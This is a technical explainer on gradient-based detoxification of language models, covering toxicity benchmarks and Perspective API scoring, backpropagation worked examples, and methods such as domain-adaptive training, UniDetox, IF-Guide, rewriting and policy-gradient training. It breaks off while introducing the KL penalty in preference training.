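# Gradient-based detoxification of language models and the access it requires

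## Toxic text, its measurement, and what a gradient does

Detoxifying a language model means making it produce less text that is rude, hateful, threatening or sexually abusive. A language model is a program that continues a piece of text, and what it writes depends on a very large set of learned numbers called weights. Gradient-based detoxification uses calculus to adjust numbers inside the model. The practitioner chooses a quantity to reduce, such as the probability of a slur, calculates how fast it would change if each of those numbers changed slightly, and moves the numbers in the direction that lowers it. Together, these rates of change are called the gradient.

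This calculation requires access to the model's internals. Anyone with enough hardware can download an open-weight model and run it, but many commercial models are reachable only through an interface (an API) that accepts and returns text. A developer who uses such a model can ask it to be polite or filter its output, but cannot compute the gradient. This restriction is different from freezing a model, which means leaving its weights unchanged. Whoever holds a frozen model may still read its weights and compute gradients through them.

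### How a harmless prompt can end badly

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities $p$ by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program then usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure, so the same prompt can lead to different continuations. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly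 zero, so a slur always has some chance of appearing unless sampling excludes unlikely tokens.

That chance depends on the model's training data, which for most models comes mainly from the web. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, ran an automatic toxicity classifier over the web text used to train GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 that became the usual subject of detoxification experiments. The classifier marked 4.3% of the documents as toxic, even though OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive Reddit forums. At least 63,000 documents had been shared on forums that Reddit later banned or put behind a warning. Training pushes the model to predict this text in the same way as the rest of the data.

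GPT-2 can produce toxic text without a prompt. When Gehman and colleagues had it generate sets of 100 unprompted passages, the most toxic passage in each set scored 0.65 on average, on a scale where 0.5 counts as toxic. They also found 1,225 prompts that led each of the five untreated models they tested to produce at least one extremely toxic continuation. Many of those prompts were toxic themselves. The innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase such as "full of". That fits how these models work, since abusive text often follows such openings on the web.

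### The standard test

To measure this tendency, Gehman and colleagues built RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings. They took sentences from an open recreation of GPT-2's training text and scored each for toxicity. Toxic sentences are rare, so they drew 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. They used the first half of each sentence, about twelve tokens, as the prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts are themselves toxic and 77,000 are not.

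Half of the original sentences were toxic, but only about a fifth of the prompts are, because the offensive part is usually in only one half of the sentence. So at least a third of the "non-toxic" prompts are the beginnings of sentences that later turned toxic. This means the non-toxic prompts aren't a random sample of harmless text, and a model's results on them probably overstate how often it would produce toxic text in ordinary use.

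The model under test writes 25 continuations of each prompt, up to 20 tokens each. At every step it samples only from the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. The classifier gives each continuation a toxicity score from 0 to 1. If $s_{ij}$ is the score of continuation $j$ of prompt $i$, and $N$ is the number of prompts, the two standard measures are

$$\text{expected maximum toxicity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j s_{ij}$$

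$$\text{toxicity probability} = \text{share of prompts with } \max_j s_{ij} \ge 0.5$$

Expected maximum toxicity is the average score of the most toxic of 25 continuations of a prompt, and toxicity probability is how often at least one of the 25 is toxic. Untreated GPT-2, the baseline a detoxification method has to improve on, has an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48 on non-toxic prompts. On toxic prompts the figures are 0.75 and 0.88.

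Both measures describe the worst case, so they give much higher figures than a typical continuation would. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, generated one GPT-2 continuation for each prompt in a subset of the same collection, and 4.2% were toxic. If every prompt carried that same risk, 25 attempts would produce at least one toxic text 66% of the time ($1 - 0.958^{25}$). The observed 48% is lower, as expected if the risk is concentrated in some prompts and nearly absent in others, though the comparison is rough because the two experiments differ in several ways. The single-continuation rate is more relevant to a reader who sees one continuation, and the worst-case measures are more relevant to a company that serves millions and will encounter the worst ones every day.

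All these scores come from the classifier Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017 to help publishers moderate comments. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that would probably make someone leave a discussion. The service also scores insults, threats, profanity, sexual content and attacks on identity, but detoxification research mostly uses the general toxicity score.

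Researchers disagree about what the score means. Gehman and colleagues read it as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues object in *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection in which half the texts were toxic, unlike any real body of text. The objection is strong because if a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of toxicity in that balanced collection, it would mean only about a 16% chance in a collection where one text in fifty is toxic. This matters little when comparing two models on the same prompts, since the ranking doesn't depend on reading the score as a probability.

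A more practical problem for comparisons is that Jigsaw retrained the classifier without announcing each new version. Hartmann and colleagues recount a later rescoring of the prompts themselves, in which about 10,000 went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. A fall in toxicity between two papers can therefore come from the classifier alone, and only scores obtained at about the same time are safely comparable. (The classifier also has biases against some groups' speech, and Jigsaw is closing it at the end of 2026.)

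Researchers still use the test. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) uses 1,200 of the toxic prompts and the 0.5 threshold to compare reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones. But GPT-2's figures are a poor guide to how current models behave. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) tested two newer models on the first 1,000 prompts, running each prompt 100 times. Most prompts never led to a toxic reply, and for one of the models, OLMo, a different classifier marked 0.6% of replies as toxic. Models without instruction tuning still produce toxic text more readily. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) report a maximum toxicity of 0.35 on non-toxic prompts for such versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, and between 0.84 and 0.86 on toxic ones. They used a different selection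 of prompts, so the comparison with GPT-2's 0.51 is only suggestive.

### Loss, gradient and a training step

Changing a model by gradient requires a loss, a single number that measures how far the model is from what one wants. In ordinary language-model training, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is zero when that probability is one, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

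Perplexity, the usual check on whether a model still predicts language well, is $e$ raised to the average loss over a long text. Gehman and colleagues measured a perplexity of 18.04 for GPT-2 on web text held out from its training, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about 18 equally likely tokens. Detoxification papers report perplexity alongside toxicity because a model that writes gibberish is also non-toxic. Jurafsky and Martin caution that perplexities are comparable only between models that divide text into tokens in the same way.

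A training step starts with a batch of text. The model computes its predictions in a forward pass, and the program compares them with the real next tokens to get the loss. A backward pass then computes the gradient, and an update moves every weight a little against it. With $\theta$ for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the size of the step, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L$$

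An example with three possible tokens, to which the model gives logits of 2, 1 and 0, shows what such a step does. The first token is toxic, and the training text continues with the second. For simplicity, the step here acts directly on the logits. For this loss, the gradient on each logit is the probability the model gave the token minus its target probability, which is 1 for the token in the training text and 0 for the rest. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) base their analysis of fine-tuning in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* on the same rule.

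| Token | Logit | Probability | Target | Gradient | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 2 | 0.665 | 0 | 0.665 | 1.335 | 0.362 |
| Training target | 1 | 0.245 | 1 | −0.755 | 1.755 | 0.551 |
| Other | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 | −0.090 | 0.087 |

One step of size 1 subtracts the gradient from the logits, which lowers the toxic token's probability from 0.665 to 0.362 and the loss from 1.41 to 0.60.

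Nothing in this calculation identifies the first token as toxic. Its probability fell the most because the model had given it the most probability and the training text contained a different token. The harmless third token's probability also fell slightly. Ordinary training on clean text therefore lowers toxicity only indirectly, through whatever the clean text contains instead. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), many more elaborate methods are variations on this step. They differ mainly in where the training examples come from, how much weight each example gets, and whether that weight can be negative, which pushes the model away from an example.

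### From logits to weights

Training changes logits indirectly, by adjusting the model's weights, because the model recomputes the logits for every text and only the weights persist. Backpropagation calculates how each weight should change by starting from the gradient on the logits and working back through the layers with the chain rule.

Suppose that the toxic token's logit comes from a chain of just two weights, while the other two logits stay fixed. The first weight, $u = 2$, multiplies an input $x = 0.5$ to give an intermediate value, or activation, $h = 1$. The second weight, $v = 2$, multiplies $h$ to give the logit of 2. The gradient on that logit is 0.665, as before. Multiplying it by $h$ gives the gradient for $v$ (0.665), and multiplying it by $v$ gives the gradient for $h$ (1.33). One layer further back, multiplying 1.33 by $x$ gives the gradient for $u$ (0.665), and multiplying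 1.33 by $u$ gives the gradient for $x$ (2.66). Every multiplication uses a weight or an activation from inside the model, so someone who knows only the output probabilities can work out the gradient on the logits but not the gradients further back.

A step of size 0.1 lowers both weights from 2 to about 1.93, and the toxic logit falls from 2 to 1.87, which makes the toxic token less likely. But the model uses the same two weights for every prompt. For a prompt whose input number is −0.5, the step raises the toxic logit from −2 to −1.87, making the toxic token more likely. For a prompt whose input number is 0, the toxic logit does not change.

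The same thing happens in full-sized models, with billions of weights in place of two. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the general formula. When a model trains on a text $x$ with target $y$, its log-probabilities on another text $x'$ change by approximately

$$-\eta\, A(x')\, K(x', x)\, G(x, y)$$

Here $G$ is the gradient on the logits of the training text, $K$ measures how much the two texts' logits depend on the same weights in the same way, and $A$ converts a change in logits into a change in log-probabilities. In the two-weight chain, the toxic logit rose for the prompt that got worse because $K$ is negative there (−2). $K$ is determined by the model and the texts rather than set directly, so the side effects of a detoxification step should be measured afterwards, on prompts not used in training.

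### Three things a gradient can change

Backpropagation through the chain produced gradients for the weights $u$ and $v$, the activation $h$ and the input $x$, and a detoxification method can act on any of them.

Changing the weights is ordinary training. Gehman and colleagues did this when they trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic documents. The change lasts and affects the model's response to every later prompt, including those unrelated to toxicity.

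Changing the activations affects only the text that the model is currently generating. Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM), another method in their comparison, feeds GPT-2's activations to a small toxicity classifier during generation and uses the classifier's gradient to shift them toward a less toxic continuation. The weights don't change, so the process has to be repeated for each new text.

The third place to intervene is the input. Before the first layer, the model replaces each token with a list of numbers, its input vector. A developer can put a few extra vectors in front of the prompt and adjust them by gradient until the output improves. The adjusted vectors generally don't match any word in the vocabulary, so nobody could type them into a chat window. Gradients at the input can also be used to find which prompt tokens contributed most to toxic output. When Zhang and colleagues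 did this, nouns made up the largest share of those tokens.

Adjusting activations or input vectors doesn't change the model's weights. But the backward pass still runs through those weights, so a customer who can only send text to an API can't use either method.

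## Further training on cleaned or selected text

A developer who can change a model's weights can keep the ordinary next-token loss and change only the training text. Early work took this text from the web or from the model itself. More recent methods work at a finer scale, down to single tokens of the training corpus.

### Clean documents and toxicity tags

Domain-adaptive pretraining continues a model's original training on text from a narrower domain, in this case inoffensive web text. Gehman and colleagues kept the least toxic 2% of the open recreation of GPT-2's corpus (about 150,000 documents) and trained GPT-2 on it for three passes. The toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 0.48 to 0.23, while perplexity on held-out web text rose only from 18.04 to 18.57. Training a second copy on the most toxic 2% raised the toxicity probability to 0.77, but perplexity only to 18.53.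 Perplexity barely distinguishes the two models, so it is useful mainly as a check for general damage.

On toxic prompts, the cleaned model still produced at least one toxic continuation 59% of the time. Gehman and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may have memorised toxic text, or that toxic examples are more salient and so harder to unlearn. Another possible reason is that clean documents rarely contain openings like the toxic prompts, so training on them changes what the model predicts after such openings only through the weights that both kinds of text share.

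Training with toxicity tags keeps the toxic text and labels it. Gehman and colleagues prefixed each document in a random sample with a "toxic" or "non-toxic" marker, trained GPT-2 on the sample, and prefixed every test prompt with the non-toxic marker. This lowered the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts only to 0.44. About 2% of the corpus is toxic, so perhaps 3,000 of the 150,000 documents carried the toxic marker, which may be too few for the model to learn the marker's meaning.

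Labels work better when they are present throughout pretraining, at least on some prompts. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a scheme that begins every training text with a sentence labelling it as toxic or non-toxic. On ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements about minority groups, the model trained with labels scored 19 out of 100 for toxicity, compared with 41 for a model trained on clean data without labels. On RealToxicityPrompts, the two models scored 30 and 31.

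### Text the model writes itself

*Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2022) replaces the web documents with text written by the model being detoxified. In its best version, the model first writes documents without a prompt, and the researchers use the first halves of the least toxic ones as prompts for new text. The model writes 100,000 documents of up to 1,000 tokens. The researchers score these with Perspective API, then use ordinary fine-tuning to train the model on the least toxic half.

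It may seem odd that a model can learn anything from its own output. Without the filter, it mostly wouldn't. If $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to a text $x$, then the average gradient over texts sampled from the model is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\big] = 0$$

The probabilities of all texts must add up to one, so the model can't make every text more likely at once. If the filter keeps exactly half of the model's own samples, the average gradient from the kept half is therefore the exact opposite of the average gradient from the discarded half, and a first step towards the clean half is also a step away from the toxic half. The equality is only approximate here because Wang and colleagues sampled from the most probable 90% of tokens. Filtered web text lacks this property because part of each step fits the subjects and style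 of the new documents.

Wang and colleagues compared training on 150,000 web documents with training on 50,000 self-generated ones, using models from 126 million to 530 billion parameters, the largest about three times the size of GPT-3. They measured toxicity probability on the full set of RealToxicityPrompts and perplexity on held-out text from the models' pretraining corpus.

| Model size | Toxicity probability: untreated | Web text | Own text | Perplexity: untreated | Web text | Own text |
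|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126M | 57% | 37% | 30% | 17.76 | 17.97 | 19.55 |
| 357M | 58% | 43% | 36% | 13.18 | 13.33 | 14.39 |
| 1.3B | 59% | 43% | 37% | 10.18 | 10.40 | 11.19 |
| 8.3B | 59% | 45% | 38% | 7.86 | 8.12 | 8.91 |
| 530B | 59% | 49% | 43% | 6.27 | 7.32 | 7.86 |

Training on the model's own text reduced toxicity more at every model size, but it also raised perplexity more. The untreated models were about equally toxic, which suggests that the toxicity came from their shared training data rather than their size. The larger models were harder to detoxify, however. Doubling the self-generated text reduced the largest model's toxicity to 41%. Making five passes over the original amount instead of three reduced it to 39%, but perplexity rose to 9.63 and average accuracy on nine language tasks was 58.8%, compared with 64.6% for the untreated model.

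Wang and colleagues also trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model on online comments that people had marked as non-toxic, but its toxicity probability rose slightly, to 61%. They suspect these comments were still more toxic on average than the filtered self-generated text.

To test whether the whole model has to change, Wang and colleagues also trained only adapters, which are small extra layers inside the model. On the 1.3-billion model, adapters did slightly worse than full training on the same web text (45% against 43%). On the 530-billion model, they did better. Wang and colleagues stopped adapter training once toxicity was close to the level that full training had reached with self-generated text. Perplexity was then 7.22 instead of 7.86, and task accuracy was 63.3% instead of 62.6%. The original weights stay intact, which probably limits the loss of quality. But adapter training still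 needs backpropagation through the whole model, and memory is a serious obstacle at this size. Backpropagation took 280 large GPUs, compared with 16 for generating text.

### UniDetox: a text that counteracts toxicity

Wang and colleagues made a new training set for each model. In *UNIDETOX*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) made one with GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and used it to train other models as well.

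UniDetox first fine-tunes a copy of GPT-2 XL on 25,150 examples of hate speech about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. It then generates text by contrastive decoding, which scores each possible next token by its log-probability under the original model minus its log-probability under the toxic copy, and samples from a softmax over these scores. Suppose the original model gives two tokens a probability of 0.10 each, while the toxic copy gives one of them 0.02 and the other 0.30. Their scores are 1.61 and −1.10, so the first token is 15 times as likely to be sampled as the second. To keep the text readable, the method excludes tokens that are much less probable under the original model than that model's most probable token. Finally, it fine-tunes the target model on the generated text.

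Lu and colleagues explain why this should work with a first-order approximation. Let $\theta$ be the weights of the original GPT-2 XL and $\tau$ the change that fine-tuning on hate speech made to them. For a small change,

$$\log p_{\theta+\tau}(x) \approx \log p_\theta(x) + \tau^\top \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)$$

Subtracting this from $\log p_\theta(x)$ gives the score of the text:

$$s(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - \log p_{\theta+\tau}(x) \approx -\tau^\top \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)$$

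A training step on $x$ moves the weights along $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)$. The score is high when this movement opposes $\tau$, so training on high-scoring text partly reverses the hate speech's effect on the model, even if the text never mentions hate speech.

The approximation holds for small $\tau$, but $\tau$ may not be small after three passes over 25,000 examples. The argument also applies only to GPT-2 XL. OPT, Falcon and LLaMA 2 have different weights, in which the same $\tau$ has no meaning, so whether the text works on them has to be tested. Lu and colleagues gave each model ToxiGen prompts and scored 25 continuations with Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier. The table shows the results before and after fine-tuning at the higher of two learning rates, for prompts about the same kinds of group as the hate speech.

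| Model | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of output | Distinct word pairs | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.78 → 0.28 | 17.30 → 10.62 | 0.41 → 0.27 | 34.4% → 30.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 0.60 → 0.33 | 10.69 → 7.85 | 0.43 → 0.23 | 39.3% → 34.0% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.58 → 0.29 | 8.56 → 7.70 | 0.42 → 0.24 | 41.7% → 36.3% |

Toxicity fell by about half or more, and it also fell for disability, a subject absent from the hate speech (from 0.49 to 0.26 on LLaMA 2). Unlike the perplexities above, perplexity here measures how easily LLaMA 2 predicts the text that the treated model writes. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so the drop in perplexity doesn't necessarily mean the text improved. The models did become more repetitive, as the number of distinct word pairs relative to length fell by a third or more. On MMLU, a four-choice exam where guessing scores 25%, the models lost between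 a third and nearly half of their margin over guessing.

The lower learning rate avoided most of the loss of variety, but on LLaMA 2 it also removed most of the benefit, with a toxicity probability of 0.55. At that rate, the contrast with the toxic model seems to matter little. On the disability prompts, OPT scored 0.56 after training on the distilled text and 0.59 after training on ordinary GPT-2 XL samples, and the gap was about as small for Falcon and LLaMA 2. On Falcon, a decoding-time method called DExperts outperformed UniDetox, reaching 0.30, though its output had a much higher perplexity. UniDetox has the practical advantage that a developer can reuse one text file and one group of settings, whereas DExperts needs a toxic model with a matching vocabulary.

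### IF-Guide: penalising the tokens behind toxicity

*IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) looks for the parts of the original corpus that make a model toxic, whereas the methods so far add text after pretraining. It uses influence functions, which use gradients to estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. An example has a high influence on toxicity if it pushes the weights in a direction that also makes toxic sentences more likely.

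Simply deleting influential documents did little to reduce toxicity. Coalson and colleagues trained Pythia-160M, a small open model, on a billion tokens of web text, removed the documents with the highest influence on toxic sentences and retrained it from scratch. Removing up to a tenth of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%. Many of the most influential documents contained common words and punctuation that help the model predict any sentence, toxic or not.

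IF-Guide therefore scores single tokens and subtracts their influence on harmless text. With $\bar g_{\text{tox}}$ for the average gradient of the log-probability of toxic sentences and $\bar g_{\text{safe}}$ for that of harmless ones, the score of token $j$ in document $i$ is

$$S_{ij} = (\bar g_{\text{tox}} - \bar g_{\text{safe}})^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{ij} \mid x_{i,<j})$$

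The matrix $H$ describes how the loss curves around the current weights, and its inverse corrects for the same push moving some weights much further than others. Computing the exact inverse is infeasible for a language model, so Coalson and colleagues approximate it. They took the example sentences from a part of RealToxicityPrompts that they didn't use for testing.

Tokens in the top 1% of scores become candidates. The procedure ranks documents by the number and scores of their candidates. It then works down the list, selecting each candidate and the tokens immediately before and after it, until it has selected 2% of all tokens, or 20 million in a billion.

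Training then starts again from scratch with a changed loss. If $T_i$ is the set of selected tokens in document $i$, the loss is

$$-\sum_{j\notin T_i}\log p_\theta(x_{ij}\mid x_{i,<j}) \;+\; \lambda\sum_{j\in T_i}\log p_\theta(x_{ij}\mid x_{i,<j})$$

The first sum is the usual next-token loss. The second has the opposite sign, so the model learns to avoid the selected tokens in those contexts. In the earlier three-token example, the toxic token had a probability of 0.665. An ordinary step on text where this token came next would raise that probability. The reversed step lowers it to 0.536 with $\lambda = 1$, the value that Coalson and colleagues chose.

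They compared this with filtering, which replaced every training document that scored above 0.25 on Detoxify with clean text. They measured toxicity probability on a balanced mixture of toxic and non-toxic prompts, and perplexity on held-out web text.

| Model | Toxicity probability: untreated | Filtered | IF-Guide | Perplexity: untreated | Filtered | IF-Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.560 | 0.304 | 0.054 | 25.84 | 25.63 | 26.77 |
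| Pythia-410M | 0.575 | 0.334 | 0.085 | 20.80 | 20.60 | 21.88 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.591 | 0.357 | 0.065 | 18.74 | 18.58 | 22.22 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.593 | 0.350 | 0.085 | 17.83 | 17.74 | 23.01 |

IF-Guide reduces toxicity far more than filtering does, and more than preference training with DPO, which left Pythia-1B at 0.433. Some of the gain probably comes from the choice of test, because the toxic examples that guided the search came from the same collection as the test prompts. Coalson and colleagues also rescored Pythia-1B's output with a classifier for implicit toxicity, such as stereotypes without slurs. On this measure, IF-Guide reduced the toxicity probability from 0.563 to 0.230, a factor of 2.4 instead of 9, while filtering reduced it to 0.410.

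The larger models improved but also became worse at predicting harmless language. Llama's perplexity rose by 29% on test text that excluded anything toxic. Coalson and colleagues attribute this to the small training corpus and expect less damage at full scale. Their fine-tuning experiment suggests an easier remedy. They continued training already trained models with the same penalty for up to 800 million tokens, which reduced the toxicity probability by a factor of 3.9 to 8.3 and raised perplexity by at most 0.5%. This worked even on Pythia-2.8B, which other researchers had trained on a different corpus, so the penalty can be effective without being applied from the start of training.

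Finding the tokens requires a trained model and a gradient for every token in the corpus. With Llama-3.2-1B, scoring a billion tokens takes 145 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU. A small model can score tokens for a larger one with little loss of quality, and combining this with faster arithmetic cuts the time to 7.5 hours. At that rate, scoring ten trillion tokens would take 75,000 GPU-hours, which a large laboratory could afford but most academic groups could not.

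### Rewriting toxic text

Deleting a toxic document also deletes its non-toxic content. *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) proposed rewriting such documents to remove the abuse while keeping the meaning.

A prompt asks Qwen2.5-3B, an open-weight model, to rewrite each toxic passage. A smaller Qwen model, fine-tuned on hate speech, runs alongside it as a warning signal. At each token, the procedure measures the distance $\delta$ between the two models' predictions and converts it to a strength between 0 and 1:

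$$\alpha = \frac{\ln(1+\delta)}{1+\ln(1+\delta)}$$

The more the models' predictions differ, the more tokens the procedure suppresses, and the more strongly. It picks the tokens that the toxic model favours most compared with the rewriting model, lowers their logits by $\alpha$ times the size of the toxic model's logit, and leaves all other logits unchanged. It produces several rewrites at different levels of randomness and keeps the one with the best average of non-toxicity and similarity to the original.

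Shao and colleagues fine-tuned four models on the rewritten text and tested them in almost the same way as Lu and colleagues did. The toxicity probability fell from 0.54 to 0.18 for GPT-2 XL, from 0.59 to 0.16 for LLaMA 2, from 0.79 to 0.16 for OPT and from 0.59 to 0.13 for Falcon. In their rerun of UniDetox, the same models scored between 0.26 and 0.42. Their abstract gives GPT-2 XL's starting value as 0.42, which is its UniDetox score. Much of the reduction came from the suppression step, since GPT-2 XL still scored 0.48 when it was trained on rewrites produced by the prompt alone.

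The training reduced the quality of the output. Its perplexity rose from 17.5 to 21.5 for GPT-2 XL, from 7.5 to 18.4 for LLaMA 2, from 16.7 to 22.9 for OPT and from 10.7 to 25.0 for Falcon, and the variety of word pairs fell by 40% or more. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have become more conservative or template-like. MMLU accuracy fell by one to four points.

The experiment doesn't test their claim that the method stops toxicity at its source. The corpus they rewrote was a collection of hate speech, and all four models had already finished pretraining on ordinary web text. They showed only that a toxic model improves when it trains on polite versions of hateful statements. The test may also have favoured the method, because most of the prompts concern the same kinds of groups as those statements. Testing the larger claim would require rewriting a pretraining corpus and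 training a new model on it.

### What a model loses if it never sees toxic text

Cleaning the corpus before pretraining is meant to keep the model from learning toxic language in the first place. Fine-tuning afterwards has to counteract toxic behaviour the model has already learned, and another user may restore it. In the IF-Guide experiment, Coalson and colleagues removed documents with the same classifier they later used to score the output, which should favour filtering. Pythia-1B trained on the filtered corpus still produced a toxic continuation for more than a third of prompts. A document with a low overall score can contain an abusive sentence, and a model can combine words from harmless contexts into an insult. A stricter filter would remove more of the toxic text, but also more useful text.

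In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters on different selections from two public corpora, including versions without the documents that Perspective API scored above toxicity thresholds from 0.3 to 0.95. The models trained on these filtered versions generated less toxic text, but they were worse at recognising toxic language and at answering questions from a range of subjects. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned every model on each task before testing it, so later training on labelled hate speech didn't make up for the removed text.

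One reason is that toxic text isn't necessarily low in quality. In their corpora, the highly toxic documents scored higher for quality than the less toxic ones, and books were both the most toxic source and one of the most useful. A filter that removes abusive forum posts also removes novels in which characters swear. The reduced ability to recognize toxicity matters most to a developer who wants the same model to moderate comments, but it may be acceptable in a model that only drafts business letters.

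Li and colleagues go further and argue that exposure to toxic text can make a model easier to detoxify. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, so concepts share directions in its activations. If toxicity is rare in the training data, its direction may overlap with those of unrelated concepts, in which case suppressing it will disturb them too. In a toy model with four dimensions and twelve patterns to learn, a rare pattern overlapped less with the others as its share of the data rose.

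Li and colleagues then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a fully open model, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan posts ranged from 0% to 25% across versions. They detoxified the models by steering, which shifts activations away from a toxic direction during generation. The table gives toxicity on a scale of 100 and the loss on ordinary web text, where a higher loss means more damage.

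| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

Without steering, the model trained on 4chan data was clearly more toxic than the clean model. With steering, it did better than the clean model, but the size of the advantage depended on the test. At a loss of about 2.85, it was less than half as toxic on ToxiGen but no better on RealToxicityPrompts. It had an advantage on RealToxicityPrompts only with lighter steering, where it matched the clean model's toxicity at a slightly lower loss.

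The benefit of including toxic text in the earlier training data depended on the fine-tuning loss. After ordinary fine-tuning on instruction data, the model trained on 10% 4chan text scored 25.8 for toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, and the clean model scored 28.0. After DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, the scores were 13.0 and 29.7. The clean model had hardly improved. This may be because a loss that contrasts two answers makes more use of a clear internal distinction between toxic and harmless text than a loss that only trains the model to imitate good answers.

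These results come from models with a billion parameters and about 20 billion training tokens, and Li and colleagues say developers should determine the right share for their own models by experiment. The "clean" training data was also cleaner than ordinary web text. A few per cent of the documents in GPT-2's training data, for example, are toxic, which already provides some of the exposure that the clean model lacked. The experiment is therefore a much stronger reason to keep some of the toxic text already in the data than to add 4chan. Whoever releases the weights should also consider that some users will run the model without detoxification, and the extra toxic text only makes the model worse for them.

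## Training against toxicity scores and preference pairs

In the methods above, toxicity scores or toxic examples determine which text a model trains on or avoids, but the loss is still based on predicting given tokens. A developer can also make toxicity part of the loss, either by rewarding the model for text that a classifier scores as harmless or by training it to favour the less toxic of two texts.

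### Turning a score into a gradient

Backpropagation can't directly lower the score that Perspective API gives a sentence written by a model, because that score doesn't change smoothly with the model's weights. The score depends on the sentence's words, which the weights influence only through a random draw. A slight change to a weight slightly changes the probability of each token. With the same random draw, the model will then usually produce the same sentence with the same score, and occasionally a different word with a very different score.

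The average score over everything the model might write does change smoothly. Let $r(y)$ be the reward for a text $y$, for example one minus its toxicity score. The average reward is the sum of $p_\theta(y)\,r(y)$ over all texts, and only the probabilities depend on the weights. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\big]$$

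The policy gradient method samples texts from the language model, scores them, and takes an ordinary training step on each one, multiplied by its reward. It needs only the numerical value of the score, so the classifier can be a remote service like Perspective API. But computing $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)$ requires backpropagation through the language model's weights, so the language model can't be a remote service.

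In the earlier example with three tokens, the toxic one had a probability of 0.665. If it gets a reward of 0 and the two harmless tokens each get a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.335. Programs usually subtract this average from each reward, which makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average, since $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)$ averages to zero over the model's own samples. The toxic token's reward becomes −0.335 and each harmless token's becomes 0.665. A step of size 1 on the logits lowers the toxic token's probability to 0.581 and raises both of the others. The third token, which lost probability in the ordinary training step, gains because the reward treats all harmless tokens alike.

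A language model can produce far too many texts to list, so the gradient has to be estimated from a few samples. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm, makes this estimate less noisy by training an additional network to predict the reward and subtracting that prediction from the actual reward. This network often doubles the number of trainable parameters. PPO also limits how far one update can change the probability of the sampled text.

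### The penalty for drifting

A model trained on the reward alone could get a perfect score by answering every prompt with the same polite sentence. PPO training of language models therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

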